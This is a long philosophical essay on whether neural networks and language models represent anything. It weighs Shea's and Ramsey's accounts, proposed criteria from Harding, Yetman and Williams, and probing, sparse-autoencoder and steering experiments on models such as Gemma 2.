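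| Number of apples | Unit matches bruising | Unit matches orchard | Sorted correctly by bruising | Sorted correctly by orchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | yes | yes | 850 | 850 |
| 100 | yes | no | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | no | yes | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 900 | 950 | 900 |

The company trained the network to send bruised apples to the left. Bruises differ in size and position, and the lighting varies, so the network reaches the right result from many different patterns of pixels. Sorting by bruising is therefore a task function, and the network performs it correctly on 950 apples.

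On Shea's account, the unit represents bruising. The network succeeds whenever the unit matches bruising but not the orchard, and fails whenever it matches the orchard but not bruising. The correlation with the orchard has some connection with success, because 85% of the hillside apples are bruised. But an explanation that cites the orchard has to add this fact about bruising, so the orchard's role is mediated. Shea's test gives the same result. If the unit matched bruising perfectly, the network would sort all 1,000 apples correctly. If the apples had come from different orchards, so that the unit matched the orchard perfectly while the bruises stayed the same, the network would still sort 950 correctly.

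In this case, the correlation that explains the network's success is also the stronger one. But suppose the company had wanted to separate the hillside apples from the rest, and training had produced a unit with the same responses. The unit would still match bruising on 950 apples and the orchard on 900. The network would now be right 900 times, and it would do better only if the unit matched the orchard more often. So the unit would represent the orchard, even though it correlates more strongly with bruising.

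A correlation still has to be strong enough to explain how the outcome became stable. How strong depends on what is at stake. Shea points out that even a very weak correlation with predators could be enough, since missing a predator can be fatal.

The two apple networks could have identical weights. The unit would then have the same effects in both networks even though its content differs, so a critic may ask why anyone should mention content at all.

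### Why a causal description isn't enough

Shea accepts that we could in principle give a complete causal description of any system without mentioning content. One of his examples is Moniac, a computer that uses water in tanks to stand for the money in the British economy. The water moves because of the pressure and the pipes, and it would move in the same way whatever it stood for. A purely causal explanation of an animal's behaviour likewise covers how its surroundings affect its senses, how the resulting internal states lead to movements, and how those movements change the surroundings. Shea claims only that citing content gives a better explanation than a purely causal one.

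In the last chapter of the book, he argues that content explains a pattern that holds across many occasions. Suppose the squirrel reaches the feeder on Monday from a fence, on Tuesday from a branch in high wind, and on Wednesday after a fall. Each trip has its own causal explanation, in which certain light falls on the retina, certain nerve cells fire and certain muscles contract. But these events differ each time, so three separate explanations do not show why all three trips end at the nuts. On all three trips, the squirrel's internal states matched the location of the feeder, and it got there.

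The same kind of explanation covers failure. If someone moves the feeder a metre overnight and the squirrel leaps to the feeder's old location, it misses because its internal state no longer matches where the feeder is now, even though its muscles respond to that state as they normally do.

Shea calls this bridging, because an internal state connects with one distant condition through many different inputs, and often with one distant result through many different movements. His example is rats running a maze, whose limb movements look almost meaningless without the maze. He compares them to the thumbs of a teenager playing a game on a phone. Somebody who can't see the screen sees only rapid, arbitrary movements, because the pattern is visible only in what happens to the character in the game.

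A critic might accept the pattern but explain it directly in terms of correlation, robustness and stabilisation, without the word "representation". Shea replies that if the critic treats these properties separately, the explanations become complicated and leave out the fact that the properties tend to occur together. Evolution and learning tend to make useful outcomes more robust, often by giving an animal internal states that keep track of its surroundings. Someone who finds one such system can therefore infer a great deal about it. If the critic accepts that the properties form a natural cluster and only refuses to call its members representations, Shea thinks the remaining dispute is about a label.

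Ramsey would not regard the label as harmless, since it invites talk of error that a theorist has to justify. But Shea does more than Dretske to justify such talk. He specifies when a state is in error and shows how the error helps to explain a failure that would otherwise be just one more causal sequence. To resist, Ramsey has to argue that tracking a condition in a way that explains success still differs from informing the rest of the system about it.

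### Firing pins and thermostats

Shea applies the argument to Ramsey's firing pin, which has no content on his account. The pin responds to a single kind of input, so there is no pattern across different inputs for content to explain. Some theories of content imply that the pin's movement means that the finger has moved and that the cartridge should fire, but an explanation that cites this content only relabels the steps of the causal explanation.

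Shea reaches the same verdict, for the same reason, about Dretske's magnetic bacteria as philosophers usually describe them. He adds that the bacterium probably has too little internal structure to count as carrying out a procedure, and that dead bacteria also line up with the field. So he agrees with Ramsey about Dretske's main example from natural selection but rejects Ramsey's general conclusion about detectors. The automatic tap that caused trouble for Ganson would presumably also fail, since its sensor responds to one kind of input.

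The requirement of robust outcomes excludes much less than one might expect. Shea discusses a plant that closes its flowers at night. If it responds only to temperature, closing the flowers is not a task function. If it also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting the evening, so closing them is a very simple task function. States inside the plant could then represent the time of day.

He says much the same about a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one that relies on thermal expansion, which controls both a radiator valve and an air vent. Its makers designed it to keep the room at a steady temperature, which it arguably does robustly. Shea accepts that its internal states have content, although attributing content to them explains little or nothing beyond what the causal description does. In his view, content doesn't exist only where it is useful to an observer. He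 thinks robustness comes in degrees, and that content generally explains more as robustness increases. One of his examples of a designed system that would be very hard to explain without content is a computer-guided missile, which can reach its target under many conditions.

Shea doesn't say whether an ordinary thermostat with one sensor represents, and his remarks support both answers. He says that a mechanism which goes into the same state at 19.5, 20 and 20.5 degrees has received one kind of input, not three. This suggests that the thermostat fails to represent for the same reason as the plant that responds only to temperature. But the cart also relies on a single measure, its position, and acts to bring it closer to a stored value. If positions of 20 and 70 centimetres count as different inputs for the cart, it is hard to see why 15 and 25 degrees wouldn't count as different inputs for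 a thermostat. Shea thinks the number of inputs depends on the facts of each case, so the boundary is less definite than the contrast with the firing pin implies.

A fire alarm is a harder case for the account. Suppose smoke, heat or a person breaking a pane of glass can close the same switch, which rings a bell. The switch correlates with fire by three different routes, and the engineers designed the system to ring in any fire, so it seems to qualify as well as the two-sensor thermostat does. Ramsey would say that the switch is still a relay, with three wires leading into it instead of one. Shea can answer that we have to mention fire, and not just smoke, heat and broken glass, to explain why the bell is useful in such different emergencies. This is a good answer to the charge that content is idle. It is less clearly an answer to Ramsey's distinction between causing something and informing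 it, because adding the second and third wires doesn't change how the switch affects the bell.

### What reviewers have said

Calder and Lee praise the book's detailed case studies in a review of the same title, but remain "somewhat unconvinced" that the account by itself supports the realism Shea wants. Shea infers that vehicles of content are real from the explanatory value of positing them, and they would like him to defend this kind of inference. They also point out that he stays neutral on whether content causes anything and claims only that it is relevant to explanations, in the way that a peg's square shape explains why it won't go into a round hole even if the forces between bits of wood are the cause. Calder and Lee regard these gaps as common to the whole debate. The gaps matter less for Ramsey's challenge, which concerns explanation.

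Egan rejects Shea's realism about content. As Shea reports her view, content is a gloss that helps a theorist understand how a computational system performs a cognitive task, and a different gloss may suit the same system in a different setting. A theorist who agreed could say that a unit represents bruising in one of the two identical apple networks and orchards in the other, without supposing that either unit really has that content. Shea replies that a system's setting is as much a fact about it as its internal properties are, so the setting helps determine the content itself, not just how a theorist describes it.

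Some philosophers think that the mind constructs colour and does not detect it. Dupre (2020), in *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea*, says that such views cause trouble for Shea, presumably because colour states have nothing outside the head to correlate with if no property of surfaces matches the colours people see. People still use colour successfully to find fruit or sort laundry, so Shea would need to explain this success by correlations with something else, such as ripeness.

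In a reply also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2022) takes up what he sees as the most critical objections from three other reviewers. Rupert argues that Shea's understanding of what the cognitive sciences explain is too narrow. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp asks what exactly a structural representation requires, and raises questions about holism, the idea that a representation's content depends on many others. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects to positing representations where they don't seem necessary for explaining behaviour, which Shea calls a fundamental objection.

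Krakauer's objection is the closest to Ramsey's. Shea can partly meet it by giving up particular cases while keeping his account, because in the book he asks only that content improve an explanation, and he allows that in some scientific theories the content may turn out to be a useful fiction. The objection is strongest for systems like the two-sensor thermostat, where Shea himself says that talk of content adds little, and weakest for animals that reach the same goal in many different ways.

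### Do trained networks have task functions?

On Shea's account, artificial networks have task functions if training has made them produce an outcome robustly. He says so about ALCOVE, and his definition requires an organism only in the part about survival, not in the part about learning. Engineers can also give a network task functions by designing it to produce certain outcomes, but Shea sets such cases aside when he explains where content ultimately comes from, because they depend on the designers' intentions.

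Networks fit Shea's account better than they fit Dretske's. In Dretske's example of Buster, the state indicated danger before learning gave it any role. In a network, training usually shapes what a hidden unit responds to and what it does at the same time. Shea allows for this and gives the training of artificial networks as an example.

His later article, *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, describes a basic deep network, one with many layers, as trained to have many dispositions to respond to inputs with particular outputs. This fits the book's account, since training stabilises such dispositions, although the article is about how networks compute. Shea thinks these networks are good models of how people do some tasks automatically. He contrasts the content-specific computation they perform with non-content-specific computation. Roughly, a step from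 "has whiskers" to "is a cat" depends on what those states are about, while copying an item out of memory works whatever the item is about. Some networks that learn from rewards and store memories of past episodes combine the two kinds of computation, as he thinks human conceptual reasoning does.

A hidden unit represents something only if its correlations help to explain how this particular network gets its results. It isn't enough that the network has a task function, because, as Shea points out, two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs by different means, and one of them may simply look up each answer in a table. A unit whose outgoing connections have been cut explains none of the network's successes, however well it detects edges.

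On Shea's account, representation also depends on history. If a computer fault copied a trained network's weights into an untrained one, the second network would produce the same outputs. But like the monkeys in the swamp, it would have no task functions until feedback had begun to shape it, so until then its hidden units would detect the same things as the trained network's without representing them.

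What a network's outputs do also matters. Shea supplied ALCOVE with boxes so that it would affect the objects it classifies, and he holds that the relevant tasks must involve things beyond the system's immediate inputs and outputs. This requirement is easier to meet for a machine that sorts apples than for a language model, which receives and produces text. Yetman departs from Shea's requirement of success in his proposed conditions for such models.

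## Conditions proposed for features in language models

On Shea's account, a state represents a condition only if its correlation with that condition explains how the system succeeds at a task. Researchers can measure what a language model's internal state correlates with, and can change the state to see what happens. Several philosophers have therefore turned accounts like Shea's into criteria that a particular feature may or may not meet.

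### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turned each into a test. Suppose the question is whether a pattern of activity represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Her criteria are that

1. the pattern carries information about the property (Information),
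2. the system uses this information to perform a task (Use), and
3. the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property on some input (Misrepresentation).

She tests for information with a probe. The probe assigns a probability to each possible value of the property, and its loss is its average surprise at the right answer. However good the probe is, this loss can't fall below the surprise that remains once the activity is known. So the loss puts a lower limit on the mutual information between the property Z and the activity h:

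I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − loss.

If half the nouns are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

Use is harder to test for, because the same activity usually carries information about many properties and nobody knows how the later layers read it. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the ways the later layers might read it. She prefers small probes that do little more than weigh and add the activations, since a powerful probe might extract information that the model can't. A good intervention makes all the successful probes for number less certain, while leaving probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the model's output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information.

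She illustrates the expected damage with a referee's example. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If someone erases the information about number, each word should end up at about 50%. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has changed the output, but this is not evidence that the model was using information about number.

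The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher could change the activity until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then became more confident that the sentence was grammatical, the original activity had misrepresented the word.

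Researchers could apply this to the edge unit's five stray firings by silencing the unit on those images and checking whether the network's answers improve. But an improvement wouldn't satisfy Ramsey. When a worn gun goes off because someone dropped it, holding back the firing pin would also have improved the outcome, so by the same reasoning the pin misrepresented the position of the trigger. The test shows that a state was wrong for the task, which can also be true of a faulty relay.

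Harding calls her criteria building blocks that supporters of different theories of representation can use in their own ways, and she doesn't claim to have a new theory herself. She says that experiments will meet the criteria only to some degree. Nobody can train every possible probe, for example, or check that an intervention left every other property unchanged. She also stipulates the task and a score for how good each output is, so she doesn't have to settle whether the model has tasks of its own, as Shea's account requires.

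### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman thinks representation explains too little if it is tied to one task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also helps her get between any other two points in the city. His four conditions therefore refer to all behaviour related to the represented condition. To extend an example he uses for probes, suppose a model translates between French and English, and one of its internal states is on when the input is French.

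- **Information.** The state carries information about the condition. A probe could tell from this state which language the input is in.
- **Exploitability.** The system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits this information. The translator can use the state to choose the language of its output.
- **Behaviour.** Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the condition. The translator chooses the right output language for long and short texts, on unfamiliar topics and despite misspellings.
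- **Role.** The state is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. If engineers switched it off, the translator would make mistakes about language, and not only about something unrelated, such as whether an animal is a dog or a horse.

The last two conditions limit what a state can represent. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink because the map's owner does nothing that relates to ink.

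When Yetman turns to experiments, he takes the success of a well-chosen small probe as evidence that a state is exploitable as well as informative. He compares this to a scavenger hunt, where an adult can surely follow the clues if a child can. But the inference fails for the edge unit whose outgoing connections have been cut. A small probe could easily read the unit, but the network couldn't make its behaviour depend on the unit. The unit also fails the Role condition, so Yetman's account as a whole still classifies it correctly.

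The Behaviour condition requires robustness, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. It doesn't require success, because Yetman thinks that what a representation leads to depends on the procedure that uses it. Someone who aligns her map's compass rose opposite to her real compass will get lost repeatedly, but the same map will guide her correctly if she aligns it properly. If representation required success, the sheet of paper would be a map only when she held it properly, which Yetman thinks is obviously false. Success doesn't require an accurate map either, since a driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything else. For these reasons he leaves out Harding's misrepresentation criterion.

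The example is less damaging to Shea than it looks. Shea needs correct representation to explain the past successes that made a behaviour stable, and he can allow that a state with content sometimes leads to failure because something else has gone wrong. A paper map also has a maker, whose intentions determine what it shows however anyone holds it. An internal state has no such maker, and if it had only ever led to failure, it is less obvious that it would be a map of anything. Dropping the requirement of success also creates a problem, because the four conditions don't specify when a state is wrong, although Ramsey regards the possibility of error as central to representation.

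Yetman claims only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient for a state to represent. He takes no position on whether they are necessary, and he doubts that anyone can give a complete analysis of the concept of representation. A feature that fails a condition might therefore still be a representation, but his account is wrong if something meets all four and represents nothing.

### The firing pin

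Ramsey's firing pin is a good candidate for such a counterexample. Yetman counts any organised physical thing as a system and allows the represented condition to be anything, so a gun with its trigger pulled is a fair test.

| Condition | Does the firing pin meet it? |
|---|---|
| Information | Yes. The pin's movement shows that someone has pulled the trigger. |
| Exploitability | Apparently. The gun's firing depends on the pin, and it fits the information, since the gun fires when someone has pulled the trigger. |
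| Behaviour | Apparently. The gun fires when someone pulls the trigger in heat or rain, at any angle and with a quick or slow pull. |
| Role | Yes. Without the pin, the gun wouldn't fire. |

Yetman could dispute either of the two less certain points. He requires behaviour to depend on the state "in a content-relevant way", and he might say that the cartridge responds only to the force of the pin. But he suggests testing for this dependence by altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes as one would expect from the supposed content. The pin passes this test, because pushing it by hand has the same effect on the gun as pulling the trigger.

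He could also borrow Shea's stricter notion of robustness, which requires a system to reach its outcome from a range of different inputs. A gun doesn't do that. But this would make the account stricter than Yetman's own definition, and he says robustness has no hard limits that apply everywhere and depends on the task and the environment.

Yetman's remarks before he introduces the conditions suggest a better answer. He contrasts reflexes, in which a stimulus leads automatically to a response, with cases in which a system forms internal stand-ins for things and processes them over time to work out what to do. A firing pin clearly belongs with the reflexes. But none of the four conditions requires this processing, so a simple reflex could meet them all. A fifth condition that required it would exclude the pin, and researchers would then have to show that a model's features meet it too.

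Yetman quotes Ramsey's 2017 complaint that "representation" has come to cover anything causally relevant to a network's processing, and he offers his conditions as a way to avoid this. The conditions exclude states that make no difference to the output, and they stop researchers from assigning contents unrelated to what the system does. But suppose a hidden unit responds to some pattern in the text and reliably makes certain next words more likely. Yetman allows the represented condition to be an aspect of the input, so the pattern qualifies, and the change in the next word is behaviour related to it. Most detectors that affect a network's output would meet his conditions in this way. His notion is therefore close to the liberal one Ramsey complains of, except that it excludes states with no effect on the output. He might not mind, because he lists feature detectors among his paradigm examples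 of representation, but Ramsey asks why they belong there.

### Memorisation and look-up tables

Yetman argues against a different kind of sceptic, who thinks that language models retrieve what they have memorised. A look-up table lists inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table up to 12 × 12, for example, gives the answer to 11 × 12 but not to 13 × 12. No model could store an entry for every possible text, just as no image network could store every possible photograph. The more plausible view is that a model stores many patterns from its training text and combines them partly by chance.

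Yetman finds versions of this view in several papers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a model would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response to answer unfamiliar inputs coherently. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". Vittoria Dentella and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". Yetman points out that the 2021 description could refer either to the task, which is to continue text according to how words combine, or to the method a model uses to do it. Only the second reading threatens his view, because the first leaves the method open.

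His argument against the table as a method is as follows.

1. A look-up table can't respond properly to inputs unlike those it has stored.
2. Some models do respond properly to such inputs. For example, a network trained on records of the board game Othello chose legal moves almost without fail even after researchers had left a quarter of the possible games out of its training.
3. So these models don't always work by looking up answers.
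4. The best remaining explanation is that they process representations.

Yetman accepts that models sometimes retrieve memorised text. The first three steps are a convincing reply to the claim that models do nothing else.

The fourth step is much weaker, for the same reason as Poldrack's argument from generalisation. A chain of detectors can also handle new inputs that contain familiar parts, and Ramsey denies that detectors represent.

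Yetman's reply to a modified version of the table view has the same weakness. Some critics compare language models to tables that retrieve approximately, by putting similar inputs into the same bucket. Suppose a crude translator has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten" and sorts words by pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" is new to it, but shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten", so the translator puts both words in the same bucket and produces *chaton*. Yetman replies that the buckets are learned representations of features of the input. However, a bucket that responds to certain letters is a detector, so the reply works only for someone who already believes that detectors represent.

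The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman similarly replies that compressing text may be how a model forms its representations. This seems right, since compression doesn't rule out representations, but compression doesn't establish them either.

Yetman also argues that behaviour alone can never settle the matter. He imagines Maha driving home from work when her partner asks her to pick up their children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road, or turned right whenever she could and happened to reach the school because of the street layout. If she fails, she may have had a good map but met a closed road. Finding out would require looking at how she chose her route, which for a language model means examining its internal states and changing them.

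### Tracking the world or tracking text

Harding's and Yetman's tests mainly concern features that covary with something. Iwan Williams considers the other main candidate for grounding representation, structural correspondence, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Williams asks whether a match between relations inside a model and relations in the world could make the model's internal states about the world, even if the model only ever receives and produces text.

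The best-known reason for doubt is another argument from Bender and Koller. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the connection and starts answering in place of one speaker. Its replies may seem sensible, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position. As Williams notes, their argument is strictly about understanding language, but it raises the same worry about internal states.

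Structural correspondence seems to let a language model represent things it has had no contact with, since a map can match a place without any contact with it. For example, researchers have found that a model's activity for colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise" differs in roughly the way the colours themselves differ. Williams warns that such matches are too easy to find to prove anything, and he adds two requirements.

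The first requirement is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing has to respond to the relations among the internal states. Neurons may differ in colour, and by chance their shades might mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade. The second, success relevance, is close to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's requirement that the match itself should help explain the system's success. Patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to be arranged like asteroids in a distant galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

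Williams then has to say whether a language model succeeds by stating facts or by predicting words. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and most people hadn't yet heard. A model that continued "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people usually write.

Like Shea, Williams looks to the process that shaped a system to determine its task. The first stage of training adjusts the model according to whether it predicted the next word in real text. Sensible continuations are often likely, but nothing in this procedure corrects a likely continuation that is false. Many models are then trained further on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, for instance by how helpful and honest they are, and engineers use these judgements to train a second network, which rewards the model for the kind of answers people preferred.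 In this stage, the meaning and truth of the answers help to cause the model's later behaviour. Williams concludes that a model with only the first kind of training has the task of predicting text, but that human feedback can give it the task of answering appropriately and truthfully. This partly meets Shea's requirement that tasks involve more than a system's immediate inputs and outputs. However, people can prefer a false answer that sounds right, so the feedback tracks truth only as well as their judgements do.

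Knowing a model's task doesn't reveal how the model performs it. A model that only predicts text might work out the facts first and use them to predict what someone would write, while a model trained on feedback might still answer from word statistics. Williams proposes to separate these possibilities by changing the arrangement of the model's internal states. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could shift the arrangement towards the real relation between countries and capitals, or towards the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

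The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses falls short of this. The researchers disturbed only the match with real geography, and they scored answers by whether they were true, even though the models had not been trained with human feedback.

This dispute is mostly about what a model represents. On Williams's account, if a model succeeds by exploiting a match between its states and the statistics of words, those states represent facts about words. So even if the octopus argument is right about coconuts, it doesn't show that the octopus has no representations at all.

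### Is talk of representation idle?

The strongest argument that models don't represent anything begins with how researchers find features. As a first pass, Williams and colleagues describe a feature as a correspondence that a model uses to carry out a task, between something inside the model and an external condition. Under this definition, explaining a model by its features already means explaining it by representations. But a probe or a sparse autoencoder shows only that the correspondence exists, so anyone who adopts the definition and calls whatever these tools find a "feature" has assumed that the model uses the correspondence.

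A sparse autoencoder can also rebuild a model's activity accurately without showing that its features are meaningful parts of the model. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains this with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, so the same strip can help rebuild many different words. What the words sharing a strip have in common depends on the typeface and the position of the cuts, not on their meaning.

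Grindrod examines how a very small language model processes the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, and finds four noticeably active features. The strongest responds to forms of the word "grow", and another responds to words that end in "-ing". A sceptic can say that these features detect pieces of text and that calling them representations of growth adds nothing. Grindrod doesn't draw this conclusion. He is arguing about whether word meanings are built from such features, and he accepts that researchers can often interpret the features and that changing them can change what a model does.

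Labels can also be wrong. Yetman reports that Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes that seemed to find where a model registers whether a sentence is true, but the probes did badly when the sentences were negated. The probes had probably picked up something that correlated with truth in the original set. The sceptic can therefore say that the tools find correlations, and that the labels people supply make the model seem to contain ideas like ours.

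The sceptic can go further with a language model than with a brain, because engineers can list every weight in the model and calculate every step from input to output. Harding finds it plausible that models represent linguistic properties, but she describes what would follow if they didn't. Our sense that they represent language would be mistaken. We could explain how a model moves points around in a high-dimensional space, and describe which inputs lead to which outputs, but no true explanation between these two levels would mention nouns, verbs or truth.

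A complete list of calculations doesn't by itself make other explanations redundant, for the reason Shea gave in discussing the squirrel. The separate calculations for thousands of sentences with singular subjects wouldn't show what these cases have in common, whereas an explanation in terms of grammatical number would. But Ramsey could accept that explanation and still reject the word "represents", saying only that singular subjects switch on a state that makes singular verbs more likely. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and a correct description of relays could do well on all three.

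A defender of representation needs a case in which calling a state a relay leaves out part of what it does. One would be a state for number that also affects whether the model later writes "it" or "they" and combines with other states to answer a question about how many people were in the room. Another would be a state that becomes active when nothing in the text has the property it usually responds to, because a later step uses that state.

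The positions therefore differ on two empirical questions. The first is whether the model uses what a feature detects, so that changing the feature changes the output in ways that fit the feature's label. Someone who thinks the labels reflect only correlations and researchers' interpretations would expect that it doesn't. Ramsey could accept that it does, since relays also have effects. The second question, which matters more for his view, is whether features work in combination and without their usual triggers.

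## Whether language models use what their features detect

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. To find out whether a model uses what the feature detects, they also have to examine how the feature affects the rest of the model. Two neuroscientists encountered this difference in the 1980s in a small network unrelated to language.

### Edge detectors in a network without edges

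In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Researchers generally concluded that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, replied that a cell's function isn't obvious from its responses. They trained a network on a task that involved no boundaries.

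Each of the 2,000 training images showed a patch of a smoothly curved, matte surface. The direction of the light and the shape and position of the surface varied, so the shading was the only clue to the shape. The network was trained to compute how strongly the surface curved and in which direction. It had 122 input units, 27 hidden units and 24 output units. After about 40,000 presentations, its outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values, and it also did well on new images.

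Most of the hidden units came to respond best to bars of light at particular angles, much like Hubel and Wiesel's cells. These hidden units fed output units for curvature, though anyone who knew only how the hidden units responded to light would have called them edge detectors. Some hidden units mainly affected the outputs for the direction of the curve. Others helped the network tell convex surfaces from concave ones and had little influence on direction. A few seemed to carry information about the ratio between a surface's two main curvatures.

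In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) concluded that it is difficult to deduce what a neuron does from its receptive field (the inputs that excite it) alone. Researchers also need to know its "projective field", the connections it makes with neurons at later stages of processing.

The network shows what cells with such responses could be doing, but not what cells in a real cortex do. Ramsey can welcome the example, because a label based on a unit's responses misdescribed the unit's job. He need not accept that the unit represents curvature instead, since a relay also has outgoing connections.

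Sejnowski and Lehky could tell a hidden unit's job from its connections because it was one step from outputs whose meaning they had fixed. A feature in a language model may be dozens of layers from the output, which is a choice among a very large number of words. Researchers therefore have to find the feature's effects by experiment, but many have relied on probes instead.

### Information that a network doesn't need

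A successful probe proves that a property can be recovered from a network's activity. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether it also indicates that the network needed the property for its task. Their networks took two sentences as input and classified the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. For example, "The dog chased the cats" implies "An animal was moving".

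From a collection of 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. A network trained only on these pairs can't learn to use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe to tell past from present tense from each network's internal activity. They repeated this with pairs that had only singular subjects and with pairs that had only singular objects. The table gives the probe's accuracy for one of their network designs. Guessing would score 50%.

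| Property | Property varied in training | Property never varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped, partly because the networks started with word vectors already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and again nearly the same in both conditions.

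They also built an artificial task to make sure the probed information was of no use. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer depended only on whether the two strings began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect whether a string contained it with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this irrelevant information.

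These results show that a network can carry information that its task doesn't require, though that information might still affect its answers. They weaken Yetman's inference from a probe's success to exploitability, and they make his separate requirement that the state play a role in producing the behaviour more important. Ravichander and colleagues used networks of an older design than today's language models and a probe with 200 hidden units, so a defender of probing could hope that simpler probes on newer models would do better.

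### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale in *AxBench*. They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. At each of two layers in each model, they tested every method on two tasks, using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The first task was to detect the concept in a passage. Some passages were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in a different sense. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept gets a higher value than a passage without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

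The second task was to steer the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary instructions. Most methods did this by adding their direction to the model's internal activity. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, as with a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the question.

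| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Small linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
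| Asking the model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe was among the best detectors but close to the worst at steering. The two sparse autoencoder rows are more informative because they compare features of the same kind. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

The models did have some use for these concepts, since they could write about them when asked. A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept even if the concept changes the model's activity along a different direction. The underlying problem, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) mention in *Steering LLMs?*, is that a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. Suppose two units have activations s + n and n, where s is the strength of a concept and n is background activity. Subtracting the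 second from the first leaves exactly s, so (1, −1) is a perfect detecting direction. But when the concept appears, only the first unit changes, so the activity moves along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second unit's activation, which the concept never does.

Steering scores therefore test a particular direction, not the concept in general. Because the probes scored low on steering, good detection alone is not enough reason to treat a probe's direction as a working part of the model. The direction that Wu and colleagues trained for both tasks shows that a single direction can both detect a concept and steer the model. But they trained it to have that influence, so its success doesn't show that the model relies on this direction when nobody is steering it.

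### Input features and output features

Wu and colleagues suspected that the sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because of poor labels, which an automatic system had written from the text that activates each feature. Soon afterwards, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the problem was the choice of features. They distinguished input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly affect the words the model produces.

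To tell them apart, they first listed the 20 words that each feature's direction most favours when fed directly into the model's final step, which turns internal activity into word predictions. They then gave each feature two scores.

- The input score is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on its list.
- The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model predict a word on its list. Arad and colleagues gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turned the feature up strongly. If a listed word then became the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the score would be about 0.8.

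They scored 100 features from every layer of the two Gemma models, 6,800 in all. Features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero in the first half of the layers, and the reverse in the last third. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. Few individual features scored high on both.

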